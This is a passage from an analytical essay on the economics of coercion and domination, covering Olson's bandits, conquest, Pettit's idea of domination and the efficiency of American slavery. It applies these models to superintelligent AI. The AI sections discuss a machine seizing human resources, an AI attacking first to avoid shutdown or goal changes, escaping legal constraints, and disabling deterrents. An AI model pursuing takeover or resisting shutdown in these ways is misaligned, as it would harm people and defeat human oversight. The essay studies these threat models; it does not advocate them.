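Martin McGuire and Olson extended the argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). A ruler who takes half of any extra output has a reason to pay for things like irrigation only if each unit he spends adds more than two units to the harvest. A community that kept the whole harvest would build anything that added more than one unit for each unit spent.

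They also considered a ruling group that earns part of the country's income by its own work. Suppose the group grows a third of the grain and must tax everyone, including itself, at the same rate. At 50 percent, it gets 25 units in tax and keeps 8.3 of its own, for a total of 33.3. At 25 percent, it gets 18.75 in tax and keeps another 18.75, for a total of 37.5, the most it can get. Everyone else keeps 37.5 units at the lower rate, compared with 16.7 at the higher one. If the group grows half of the grain or more, it does best by not taxing for its own benefit.

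This protects people better than a stationary bandit does, because the rulers lose directly when they discourage production. But it works only if the rulers can't tax others without taxing themselves. If the group that grows a third of the grain can tax only outsiders, it will tax them at 50 percent, keep its own 33.3 units and collect another 16.7. It then has 50 units, and the outsiders are back to 16.7. A ruling group that can single people out by race, religion or place of birth therefore has much less reason to spare them.

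A ruler also has a stake in future harvests only if he expects to still be in power to collect from them. Olson noted that an autocrat who fears losing power soon has reason to seize whatever he can now, and so behaves like a roving bandit. Subjects may therefore have a selfish reason to want even a greedy king to live long and leave his throne to his son.

### Whether conquest pays

The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest did not pay for modern countries. He thought that an industrial country's wealth consisted largely of credit, contracts and trade, which a conqueror would destroy by trying to seize them. If the conqueror respected property instead, the inhabitants would keep their wealth. Germany had annexed Alsace in 1871, but the inhabitants still owned the farms and factories, so Angell could not see how ordinary Germans had become richer.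 He did not claim that war had become impossible, though people often remember him as saying so.

The political scientist Peter Liberman tested this view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He examined industrial societies under occupation: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland after it, Western Europe under the Nazis, Japan's empire in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror can often take a great deal from a modern economy.

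Under the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France 20 million marks a day for the cost of occupying it. Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimated in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008) that France's payments came to more than a third of its national output in 1941 and 1942, and more than half in 1943. Germany needed relatively few police of its own to do this, because French officials went on collecting taxes and making arrests.

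The economist Paul Marer estimated that the Soviet Union took about 14 billion dollars from Eastern Europe in the first decade after the Second World War, roughly what the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. In later decades the Soviet Union probably supported some of the same countries by selling them cheap oil, although economists disagree about how much this cost.

Resistance sometimes worked for a while. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect reparations, the German government paid miners and railway workers to stay home, and the occupiers at first got very little coal. But supporting the strikers ruined Germany's finances. The government gave up in September, and the mine owners agreed to resume deliveries.

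Liberman argued that industrial societies have more to take because their people produce far more than they need to survive. Railways, telephones and written records also help the occupier watch them. A country might be better off if everyone refused to work for the conqueror, but each worker who refuses risks prison or hunger and makes little difference alone. Angell may have been right about conquerors who respect property, but Liberman's cases include several who didn't.

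Liberman's findings don't show that wars of conquest are usually profitable, because he asked what a conqueror could extract once in control and left aside the cost of getting there and the enemies that conquest creates. Germany lost the war, and French output in 1944 was only about half its pre-war level, so the extraction could not have gone on for long. Modern production may also be harder to seize. Stephen Brooks argued in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that firms now spread their work across many countries, so an invader would capture only part of what makes a factory valuable.

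### What control costs

A ruler has to pay guards and inspectors, and people who gain nothing from working well tend to work badly. These are the best reasons to think that an efficient agent would trade with the weak instead of ruling them. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), a study of a Malaysian rice-growing village, James Scott described how poor villagers resisted the rich without openly rebelling, by working slowly, pilfering and pretending not to understand.

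The costs of using force can exceed the gains, as Bruno's dealings with Angela show. Bruno gets 23 bushels if Angela is free to refuse his offer and 31 if he can force her to work, so force is worth at most 8 bushels to him. If a guard costs 5 bushels and Angela's reluctance reduces the harvest by 4, Bruno gets only 22. He would get one bushel more if he dismissed the guard and left her free to refuse.

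People are harder to coerce when their work needs care and initiative. An overseer can count sacks of grain, but he can't easily tell whether a mechanic tightened every bolt or an engineer kept her best idea to herself. A ruler may therefore grant such workers freedom or pay them in return for their care and initiative. A ruler who depends on armed guards also has to keep them content and may have reason to fear them.

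But an efficient ruler looks for ways to make control cheaper. If cameras and software reduced the cost of watching Angela from 5 bushels to 1, Bruno would get 26 bushels by forcing her to work, even though she would work poorly, so he would go back to force. Machine guards might never need wages or refuse an order. So coercion may be wasteful at one time and not later, even if Angela suffers just as much from it.

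### Good treatment at a ruler's pleasure

Even if the costs of control lead a ruler to treat his subjects mildly, he still dominates them in the sense that the philosopher Philip Pettit defined in *Republicanism* (1997). *Domination* is the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person who interferes can do it as he pleases, without having to take account of the other's interests or opinions. A master who can whip his slave at will dominates her even if he never does, but a law doesn't dominate people who can challenge it in court and help to change it.

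In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit used the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* as an example. Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes. But husbands in 1870s Norway had legal power over their wives, so she can do these things only because he allows it. She has to keep him in a good mood, and she has no protection when he turns on her.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom as the absence of interference, argued that we can explain what is wrong here without a separate idea of domination. A person who must flatter a master to avoid punishment cannot both speak frankly and go unpunished, so she is already less free in the ordinary sense. If there is no chance that the master will interfere, they saw no reason to call her unfree. Pettit replied that this would let people become free by winning the favor of those with power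 over them, which seems a strange way to get freedom.

Even people who side with Carter and Kramer and care only about what actually happens to Nora have a practical reason to worry about domination. An efficient ruler is kind only as long as it serves his interests. Olson's ruler leaves his subjects 25 units because he would get less by taking more. He would lose that reason if a machine could farm the land better than they did.

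### Thompson's superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revision of the 2025 paper, Thompson (2026) applies this logic to the machine that wants people's zinc and gives their welfare no weight. Thompson weakens the human position in stages and asks at each one what would restrain the machine.

At first, a government can still punish theft. The machine would rather steal than pay, but it would rather pay than steal and be fined or lose its electricity. It will trade if it expects punishment, and it will expect punishment only if punishing is better for people than putting up with the theft. Suppose a theft leaves people 5 units worse off, and punishing it would leave them another 8 units worse off. If they meet the machine only once, they will let the theft pass, so the machine will steal. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some harm from such machines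 for this reason, just as societies tolerate some crime.

The machine then becomes too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each machine controls its own area, and people can move part of their zinc production between areas. A machine that steals everything this year will have fewer people to take from next year, so it may take only some of the zinc. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if they can leave, they can take their wealth with them, and a rival takes less. For example, a farmer who flees can take her skills and perhaps her tools, but she has to leave her field behind.

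In the next stage there is only one machine, or the rivals collude, and people have nowhere to go. The machine can take everything now, which discourages people from producing later, or it can tax them every year like a stationary bandit. Let *S* be what it gets from taking everything in the first period, *s* what it can then take in each later period, and *T* what it gets from taxing in every period. With a discount factor of *δ*, taxing is at least as good as stealing when

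*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* must be at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

Suppose theft is worth 100 units now and 10 in each later period, while taxation is worth 40 every period. The machine taxes if its discount factor is at least 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units and stealing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110, so the machine steals.

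Thompson expects such a machine to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AI systems only short-term goals to make them safer could backfire. Researchers have proposed this because a short-sighted system has less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. But if such a system became powerful anyway, it would have reason to seize what it could immediately, like an autocrat who expects to lose his throne tomorrow.

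But a long life may not be enough to make the machine patient. If it can invest what it seizes and increase its resources by half every period, then 100 units now are worth 150 next period, and its effective discount factor is only 0.67 even if it expects to live forever. If it can double its resources every period, the discount factor is 0.5, and it steals. Expecting a newer system to replace it would have the same effect.

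The model depends even more on people being hard to replace. It assumes that the machine gets much less after a theft because people produce less. If the machine could use the stolen land and equipment to produce 40 units a period alone, the threshold would rise to 1, which no discount factor reaches. If it could produce 50, it would do better to steal, however patient it was. Thompson answers that people may still have a comparative advantage in producing zinc, and the restraint on the machine depends largely on whether he is right.

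Patience also doesn't guarantee people much, even if they remain useful. In the 2025 version of the paper, Thompson allowed that a patient agent could be a "rational slave-owner", which might look after people's health for the same reason that a farmer services a tractor. In the newer version, he suggests that it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate and a cap on its share so that people would invest more. But a ruler whom nobody can punish will struggle to make such a promise believable, which is why Acemoglu's farmers refused to drain their fields.

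#### Payment in advance

In the last stage, the machine has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive until the machine pays them in advance. Thompson took this idea from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa, where producers too weak to defend their goods kept little worth stealing and sold on credit.

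The machine will pay if the delayed trade is worth more to it than ignoring people. If the zinc is worth 50 units to the machine on delivery and the machine could gain 30 by spending its time elsewhere, it pays when its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves people alone with what little they have.

The argument is ingenious because it works even though people are much weaker and the two sides never meet again. In Thompson's ranking of outcomes, people who receive advance payment do better than those who pay tax to a permanent ruler, although he describes this last stage as the bleakest. But the threat to produce nothing works only if the machine can't force people to work. It also protects only goods that don't yet exist, so it doesn't protect the zinc ore in the ground or the land above it.

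Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither punish their ruler nor escape, and the ruler is short-sighted. This follows in his model, but outside it, a patient ruler who no longer has any use for people could be as dangerous as a short-sighted one.

### Rights that would make trade pay

If restraint depends on how much each side gains from trade, laws that make trade more valuable might help. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. They compare these rights to the ones corporations already have. They aim to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

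Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which can switch it off or change its goals at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable system with different goals would have reason to attack before the company did either, and people would have reason to attack first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

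A treaty not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough either, since people could take the right away later and might gain by doing so. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

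Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But with a discount factor of 0.999 from one exchange to the next, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth only 3,000 today, so no number of them would be enough. The discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. A factor that high may be realistic if there are thousands of exchanges a day, since little time would pass between them, but the argument works only if trade is fast or valuable as well as long-lasting.

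Their model also ends when one side wins, so the victor gets 5,000 and earns nothing afterwards. If the stronger side could use what it captured to earn 3 a period by itself, it would gain more by attacking than by trading, however long the trade lasted. Like Thompson's machine, it would then hold back only if people added something it couldn't easily replace.

Even with the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein assume, peace isn't certain. Each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think that passing such laws could help by showing that people understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue them.

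They also explain why the right to make contracts isn't enough without the other two rights. Someone who can destroy a trading partner with impunity can turn every offer into a threat. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. People who had lent these merchants money couldn't get it back, so foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese.

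As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in modern times in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern people of roughly equal ability who needed one another's work, so they don't show whether trade would restrain an agent that didn't need others' work.

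Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make a difference only for AI systems of moderate power, which would lose a lot in a war with people and would still gain from trading with them. They write of systems with no such constraints, "We are dead either way." They also admit that a moderately powerful system could use its earnings to escape these constraints. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy or to reproduce.

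Goldstein makes a similar distinction in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he notes that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. He also argues that peace between people depends on institutions and shared expectations that developed over a long time and might not extend to machines. For example, two countries at war can agree not to attack each other's cities, but a machine may have no cities to protect.

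*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI system inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and of the computing power it needs to exist. The paper argues that if the system's survival were secure, a violent takeover would be inefficient because of the risk and energy involved. But this removes only one motive for attacking, since a system that feels safe may still want what others own.

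Matthew Barnett, who has written about the economics of AI, relies more on the rule of law as a whole than on any particular bargain. He argues that AI systems that could earn wages and own property would have little reason to steal, because they would want their own property to be secure. Each generation of systems would also know that better ones would eventually make it obsolete. It might respect the property of defenceless people to avoid setting a precedent that could later be used against it, much as workers who expect to grow old have a reason not to rob pensioners.

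Fear of setting a precedent may be the best reason to expect restraint from a society of powerful agents, because it could protect even people whose work was worth nothing. But powerful groups have often respected each other's property while taking other people's. European settlers in North America used courts and title deeds to divide up land they had taken from Native Americans. Machines would hold back for fear of a precedent only if they believed that robbing humans made other machines more likely to rob them.

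### What comparative advantage guarantees

Most of these arguments assume that people would remain useful to machines that were better than them at everything. *Comparative advantage*, a well-known idea in economics, gives a reason to think this possible. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by doing it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice is twice as fast, but she would lose 500 dollars in fees by doing the work herself, so she hires Betty.

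A superintelligence might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that only wants to find prime numbers. If computing power limits its search, it might pay people to maintain its servers instead of using some of that power to control robots. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would give up by using its computing power for anything else.

But the argument shows only that both sides can gain from trade compared with ignoring each other. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living wage, or the safety of land that the stronger side wants. He notes that people sent horses to glue factories once they had cars. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do useful work,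 but often not enough to pay for their hay. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* develops the same example.

Suppose a person's daily work saves a machine resources worth 5 units, and she needs 2 units a day to live. The land and sunlight she uses would be worth 1 unit a day to the machine if she were gone. The machine can then gain up to 3 units a day by keeping her alive and working, compared with 1 unit from removing her. Things could change in two ways:

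| | Her work is worth | She needs | Her land is worth without her | A machine that can take the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 2 | 1 | Keeps her: 3 is more than 1 |
| Machines become cheaper | 1 | 2 | 1 | Removes her: she costs more than she brings in |
| Her land becomes more valuable | 5 | 2 | 8 | Removes her: 8 is more than 3 |

In the second case, she still has a comparative advantage in some task, and the machine would gain by hiring her at any wage below 1 unit, but she would starve on that wage. In the third case, the wage could easily support her, but the machine gains more from the land. In general, it has a reason to keep her only if her work is worth at least as much as what she needs plus what her land would yield without her. Bruno used the same reasoning when he drove Angela off to make room for a machine.

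If the law protects her ownership of the land in the third case, she can rent it to the machine for up to 8 units a day and buy everything she needs elsewhere. The change that gave the machine a reason to remove her would then make her rich. Comparative advantage is the same either way, so her safety depends on whether anything stops the machine from taking the land.

Salib and Goldstein agree that much depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need computer chips to live, so a machine short of chips has a reason to hire them. But people do need energy. If the machine is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein write, its incentive is to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

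#### Replies to the objection

Some economists reply that people are much less replaceable than horses were. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human abilities differ enough from those of AI for people to specialise, and that human owners of AI would spend some of their profits on things that people make. The post presents this as plausible rather than certain, and notes that higher wages are not guaranteed. The claim about owners' spending also depends on people continuing to own the AI.

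Others who accept the theory of comparative advantage make the same concession about wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that comparative advantage would leave people with useful things to do, but that they would need other mechanisms to flourish because the market wage may be too low. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains.

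*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy with many people and AI agents. In the model, agents that are much more powerful than the rest bring the weaker ones no economic benefit, because in equilibrium the weaker ones don't use what the powerful ones sell. This conflicts with the usual lesson of comparative advantage, that both sides can gain from trade even when they are very unequal, so the result must depend on features of the model that the simple theory leaves out. If the result held more widely, people would have little to lose by keeping such agents out of their economy, and the agents would have little to lose by attacking people, since there would be no trade for a war to interrupt.

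Salib and Goldstein suggest that greater ability might make machines less dangerous in one respect. A machine short of energy might learn to build fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarce resource and people would be useful again. Even then, a machine with almost unlimited goals may find a use for every additional source of energy. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely because companies train AI systems to keep trying until they solve hard problems, and a system that settled for a little power would be less profitable.

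People could also make an attack less worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources the machine values if the machine took over. Like a credible threat to burn the harvest, this would help the weaker side even if its work was worthless. But an accident could set the system off, and a sufficiently capable machine might disable it first.

Yudkowsky argues mainly against the hope that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a machine collecting all the rest would give up only that fraction by letting sunlight reach us. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

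One reply, posted on the forum LessWrong under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, is that this ignores a better argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks a superintelligence might care about people a little, even if it cared far more about other things. By Yudkowsky's figures, a little would be enough, because leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of the machine's resources. The machine would be doing this out of concern for us, though, since it could still get more of whatever else it wanted by taking that sunlight too.

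## Slavery and the meaning of efficient labour

A master who loses money by forcing people to work has a reason to free them. Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought this was true of masters in general. He claimed that the work of slaves seems to cost only their keep but is the most expensive of all, because people who can never own anything have no reason to work well. Smith thought slavery survived because people enjoy dominating others, and because crops such as sugar and tobacco earned enough to cover the extra cost.

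If Smith was right, slave labour cost more than free labour, and a planter who cared only about profit would have hired free workers. Economists have tested this most thoroughly on the American South, where about four million people were enslaved in 1860.

### The output of slave farms

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman compared southern and northern farming in 1860. They concluded that southern agriculture was about 35 percent more efficient than northern agriculture, and slave farms about 40 percent more efficient. As the economist Thomas Weiss recounts in a review essay, they also argued that buying slaves was as profitable as the best investments in manufacturing, and that slavery was growing stronger when the Civil War began.

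The 35 percent comes from an index of *total factor productivity*, which divides the value of a region's output by a weighted combination of the labour, land and capital that went into it:

productivity = output / (labour<sup>0.58</sup> × land<sup>0.25</sup> × capital<sup>0.17</sup>).

With these weights, a region that has 10 percent more labour than another, and the same land and capital, should produce about 5.7 percent more. If it produces more than that, it has a higher index. The index measures whatever output the listed inputs don't account for, so it isn't a direct measure of how hard people work or how well anyone manages them.

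Fogel and Engerman explained much of the difference by the *gang system*. On large plantations, overseers organised field hands into teams that worked at a fast, steady pace, like workers on an assembly line. Fogel and Engerman thought slaves worked hard largely because they expected rewards. They estimated that a typical field hand received about 90 percent of the income he produced over his lifetime, and that hands were whipped 0.7 times a year on average.

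Critics attacked both figures. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later estimated that slaves received only about half of what they produced. The historian Herbert Gutman pointed out that Fogel and Engerman had taken the whipping figure from a single plantation's records and had miscounted them. By his count of the same records, a slave was whipped there every four and a half days. Each whipping also gave the slaves who watched a reason to work faster.

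Events after emancipation also suggest that force mattered more than rewards. Some planters offered gang workers more than twice what sharecroppers earned by farming a plot for part of its crop. Yet by Fogel and Engerman's own account, planters could not keep the gangs going once they lost the right to use force.

### What the index leaves out

David and Temin (1974), in *Slavery*, objected that the index did not allow for how long people worked. They estimated that the longer southern season added about 10 percent to the working year, and that slaves worked 16 to 22 percent more hours than free southern farm workers. Together, these corrections raise the slave farms' labour by 28 to 34 percent. Because labour has a weight of 0.58, total inputs rise by 15 to 19 percent, and the slave farms' advantage falls from 40 percent to between 18 and 21 percent.

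Suppose a free worker grows 60 bushels in 2,000 hours a year, and an enslaved worker on similar land grows 80 bushels in 2,800 hours. The enslaved worker produces a third more per year but slightly less per hour. If an efficiency index measures labour by the number of workers, the second farm scores higher only because its worker works 800 more hours.

David and Temin also questioned how the index measured land. Fogel and Engerman treated cheap land as poor land, which cut the South's measured land by 60 percent and raised its measured productivity by about a quarter. Without that adjustment, the South's overall advantage would have been about 7 percent instead of 35. Some adjustment is reasonable because soils differ, but southern land may also have been cheap for reasons unrelated to fertility, such as being hard to reach or expensive to borrow for.

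The historian Thomas Haskell argued in The New York Review of Books in 1974 that the index might be measuring the world's demand for cotton. The index values output at market prices, because there is no other way to add cotton to peas and chickens. A farmer whose crop is in great demand can therefore look efficient even if he runs his farm badly. Haskell imagined Turkish opium growers with primitive methods outscoring mechanised American wheat farmers.

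He also noticed that slave farms in the older southern states had a 19 percent advantage over free northern farms, while those in the newer southern states, where conditions suited cotton best, had a 53 percent advantage. Enslaved people are unlikely to have become so much more diligent when their masters moved them from Virginia to Mississippi.

These objections weaken the finding but do not refute it. According to Weiss, a leading textbook called the measurement robust but noted that many scholars were unsure how to interpret it. When Robert Whaples surveyed economic historians in 1995, only 28 percent of the economists and 35 percent of the historians rejected the claim that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free agriculture.

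Smith was probably wrong about cotton plantations if his claim was that slaves produced less than free workers would have. He may have been right about other places. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that both farming and industry became more productive after Russia abolished serfdom.

But even a perfect version of this index would measure only productive efficiency. If an overseer makes people hoe faster, the harvest grows with the same number of workers and hours, so the index rises even though the work exhausts them more. Fogel himself later concluded that masters had overworked pregnant women so badly that infant death rates reached extraordinary levels. Those deaths affect the index only if they change the harvest or the size of the workforce.

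### Counting costs that masters did not pay

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, accept that slavery raised output. But they measure efficiency by surplus, and argue that slavery was extremely inefficient once we count the harm it did to the slaves.

A planter will keep buying slaves as long as each one produces more than she costs him. His private cost, *r*, is her food, clothing and shelter, plus the yearly return he could have earned by investing her price elsewhere. Competition among planters raises the price of slaves until *r* equals the value of what one more slave produces. The planter doesn't need her consent, so he ignores *c*, the full cost that enslavement imposes on her.

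A free worker takes a job only if the wage, *w*, makes up for what the work costs him. Hornbeck and Logan assume that for one more free worker, the wage equals both his output and his cost. If one person moves from slavery to free work, output therefore changes by *w* − *r* and costs change by *w* − *c*. The gain is

(*w* − *r*) − (*w* − *c*) = *c* − *r*.

Suppose a slave produces 80 at a cost of 80 to her master and 200 to herself. As a free worker, she would produce 60 at a cost of 60.

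| | Output | Cost to the employer | Cost to the worker | Output minus the worker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved | 80 | 80 | 200 | −120 |
| Free | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Change | −20 | −20 | −140 | +120 |

The harvest falls by 20, but costs fall by 140, so the surplus rises by 120, which is the difference between 200 and 80. We don't add the master's 80 to the slave's 200 because the 80 consists of her keep and the return on owning her, which are shares of the harvest rather than additional costs of growing it.

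When Bruno could threaten Angela, the surplus from her work seemed to rise because the calculation subtracted from her output only what he had to leave her. Hornbeck and Logan also subtract costs from output, but they try to measure the worker's cost as the compensation she would need to accept the work freely, which a threat can't reduce.

#### From 4 percent to 35 percent

Hornbeck and Logan put the income from free farm labour in the South in 1860 at about 40 dollars a year per person, counting children. For slaves the figure, *r*, is 60 dollars, half of which they consumed themselves. Estimating *c* is harder.

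The lowest estimate uses the wages that planters offered for gang labour after emancipation, which were about 2.5 times ordinary pay. This implies a cost of at least 100 dollars and a gain of 40 dollars for each person freed. For four million people, the gain totals 160 million dollars, or 3.8 percent of GDP.

The highest figure in their main range uses the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If people accept an extra 1 percent risk of dying in a year for additional pay equal to one and a half years' income, a statistical life is worth 150 years' income. For someone with an income of 40 dollars a year, that is 6,000 dollars, or 420 dollars a year at 7 percent interest.

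| How they estimate the cost to a slave | Yearly cost | Gain from freeing one person | Total gain as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 3.8% |
| Gang pay, plus ordinary pay for the rest of her time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Statistical life worth 100 years' income | $280 | $220 | 21% |
| Statistical life worth 150 years' income | $420 | $360 | 35% |
| Statistical life worth 200 years' income | $560 | $500 | 48% |

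Hornbeck and Logan estimate that the gain from emancipation was equivalent to raising the productivity of the whole economy by 4 to 35 percent, or to between 7 and 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. If slavery cost a slave 420 dollars a year, she got 30 dollars back as food and other goods, and the master kept 30. The other 360 dollars, about 86 percent of her loss, benefited nobody.

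#### How far to trust the estimates

David and Temin had already questioned the evidence for gang wages, which came from four Louisiana plantations in 1865 and 1866. Bad weather had reduced sharecroppers' earnings in those years, which made gang wages look unusually high by comparison. And many freed people in Louisiana did accept wages. In May 1866, only 21 percent of the workers supervised by the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that oversaw their contracts, were sharecroppers.

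If gang labour had required only 1.5 times ordinary pay, *c* would have been 60 dollars and the lowest estimate would have fallen to zero. But this calculation counts only the harm of hard work. It leaves out the whippings, the sale of family members and the master's control over the rest of the day.

The range also depends on the estimate of *r*. Hornbeck and Logan's figures imply an average slave price of about 430 dollars, although one estimate of actual prices in 1860 is 750. They attribute the gap to buyers' expectations that slaves would become more valuable. With a price of 750 dollars and the same interest rate, *r* would be about 82 dollars. The lowest estimate would then fall by more than half, to about 1.7 percent of GDP, while the highest would hardly change, at about 32 percent.

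Using the value of a statistical life is more controversial. People who accept a small risk of death for extra pay aren't putting a price on certain death, and slavery is not the same as death. The figure may be too high if most enslaved people would have chosen slavery over dying. Hornbeck and Logan reply that they need only assume people would often risk death to escape. Some former slaves did say they would rather die than go back, and many who might have fled stayed because their masters would have punished their families.

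The figure may also be too low. It rises with income, so it gives less weight to people who would have been poor even after emancipation. The reasoning in the toxic-waste memo had the same flaw. If Hornbeck and Logan use the average American income of 130 dollars instead of 40, the gain rises from 35 to 125 percent of GDP.

DeLong comments on an earlier version of Hornbeck and Logan's paper in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?* He finds their case convincing but asks what their total measures, since it counts a dollar of gain to a slave the same as a dollar of loss to a slaveholder. He points out that freedom was especially precious to those who gained from emancipation, and that those who lost were rich. He would rather add up welfare directly, counting each person equally.

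The result also depends on who initially owns the slave's labour. In the example, suppose that 40 of the master's 80 pays for her keep, so he makes 40 a year from her. If she were free, she would earn 60 and need 40 to live on, so she could pay him at most 20 a year for her freedom, and he would refuse. But if she owned herself, he couldn't profitably offer her more than 80 a year to become his slave, and she would want at least 200.

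Bargaining would therefore leave her enslaved if she started as a slave and free if she started free. Hornbeck and Logan measure her loss by what she would demand to give up her freedom, because her inability to pay for it reflects her poverty, the law and the difficulty of borrowing against future earnings. That is surely the better measure, but it starts from the view that people own themselves, and, as Dworkin argued, we can't derive such a starting point from a calculation of efficiency.

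### If masters had extracted more

Hornbeck and Logan concede that slavery could have been efficient in principle. If masters had extracted enough for the average slave to sell for 5,600 dollars, *r* would have risen to about 420 dollars and matched their main estimate of *c*. In the example, if the slave produced 250 instead of 80 at the same personal cost of 200, her enslavement would add 50 to the surplus, and freeing her would reduce it.

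Her life would be just as bad in both cases. Anyone who condemns slavery *because* it was inefficient must therefore accept that it could have been justified under a master who was better at extracting output. Hornbeck and Logan say that slavery would have been wrong even if it had been an economic success. Their finding is a reply to people who think that abolition required sacrificing prosperity for morality. It doesn't explain why slavery was wrong, and it gives no reason to expect a more capable master to be kinder.

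A master's interest in his property gave slaves some protection. In 1849 one slaveholder recalled a time when a farmer could wear out one slave and buy another, and said that slaves had since become too expensive for that. Hornbeck and Logan compare this restraint to the care people take with a mule or a machine that might break down. The restraint protected people only as far as they were worth money to someone. Young children had a low market value, although their parents valued them greatly, and enslaved infants died at about twice the national rate.

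### How emancipation could raise output

Hornbeck and Logan's calculation omits much of what freed people might do, such as leaving the South or doing other kinds of work. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) built a model of the whole American economy in 1860 to estimate how emancipation would have changed it. They combined complete census records of free and enslaved people with data on wages, farms, factories and transport costs. They assigned the 1.94 million enslaved workers aged 16 to 50 in these records to agriculture, manufacturing or services in each county according to their masters' occupations.

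Free people in the model choose where to live, what work to do and how much to work, with the aim of making their own lives go as well as possible. Masters make these choices for their slaves with the aim of maximising profit. The only limit on masters is that a slave must not prefer the risk of trying to escape. Allen and colleagues assume that free and enslaved workers would otherwise behave alike, so any difference between them comes from slavery.

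The census data are consistent with this account. Free people tended to avoid counties where malaria was common, while masters concentrated slaves there. Slaves were also more numerous farther from the free states, where escape was harder.

To estimate how much masters kept, Allen and colleagues used payrolls from army forts, which hired slaves to work beside free people. For the same job at the same fort, a master received about 18 percent less for a slave's work than a free worker earned. Allen and colleagues think the difference paid for the slave's food and lodging, so slaves received about 18 percent of the value of their work. Frederick Douglass, who worked in the Maryland shipyards before he escaped, earned up to $9 a week and valued his board at $2.50, or about 28 percent of that.

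They then removed slavery from the model in stages and expressed the freed people's welfare as the yearly pay that would make life under slavery equally good.

| What changes | Equivalent yearly pay under slavery | GDP compared with slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $61 | Same |
| Masters can no longer force people to work harder | $281 | 0.9% lower |
| People also keep everything they earn | $507 | 6.5% higher |
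| They also choose their work and home, but only in the South | $603 | 2.9% lower |
| They can live anywhere in the country | $788 | 9.1% higher |

The welfare of the enslaved rises by 1,192 percent through three gains. Ending forced effort is worth a 361 percent increase in pay, keeping their earnings is worth a further 81 percent, and choosing their work and home is worth another 55 percent. These gains multiply (4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55), so welfare rises to about 12.9 times its original level. The welfare of free workers falls by 0.7 percent because they face more competition for the better jobs and places, and slaveholders lose all their profits from slavery.

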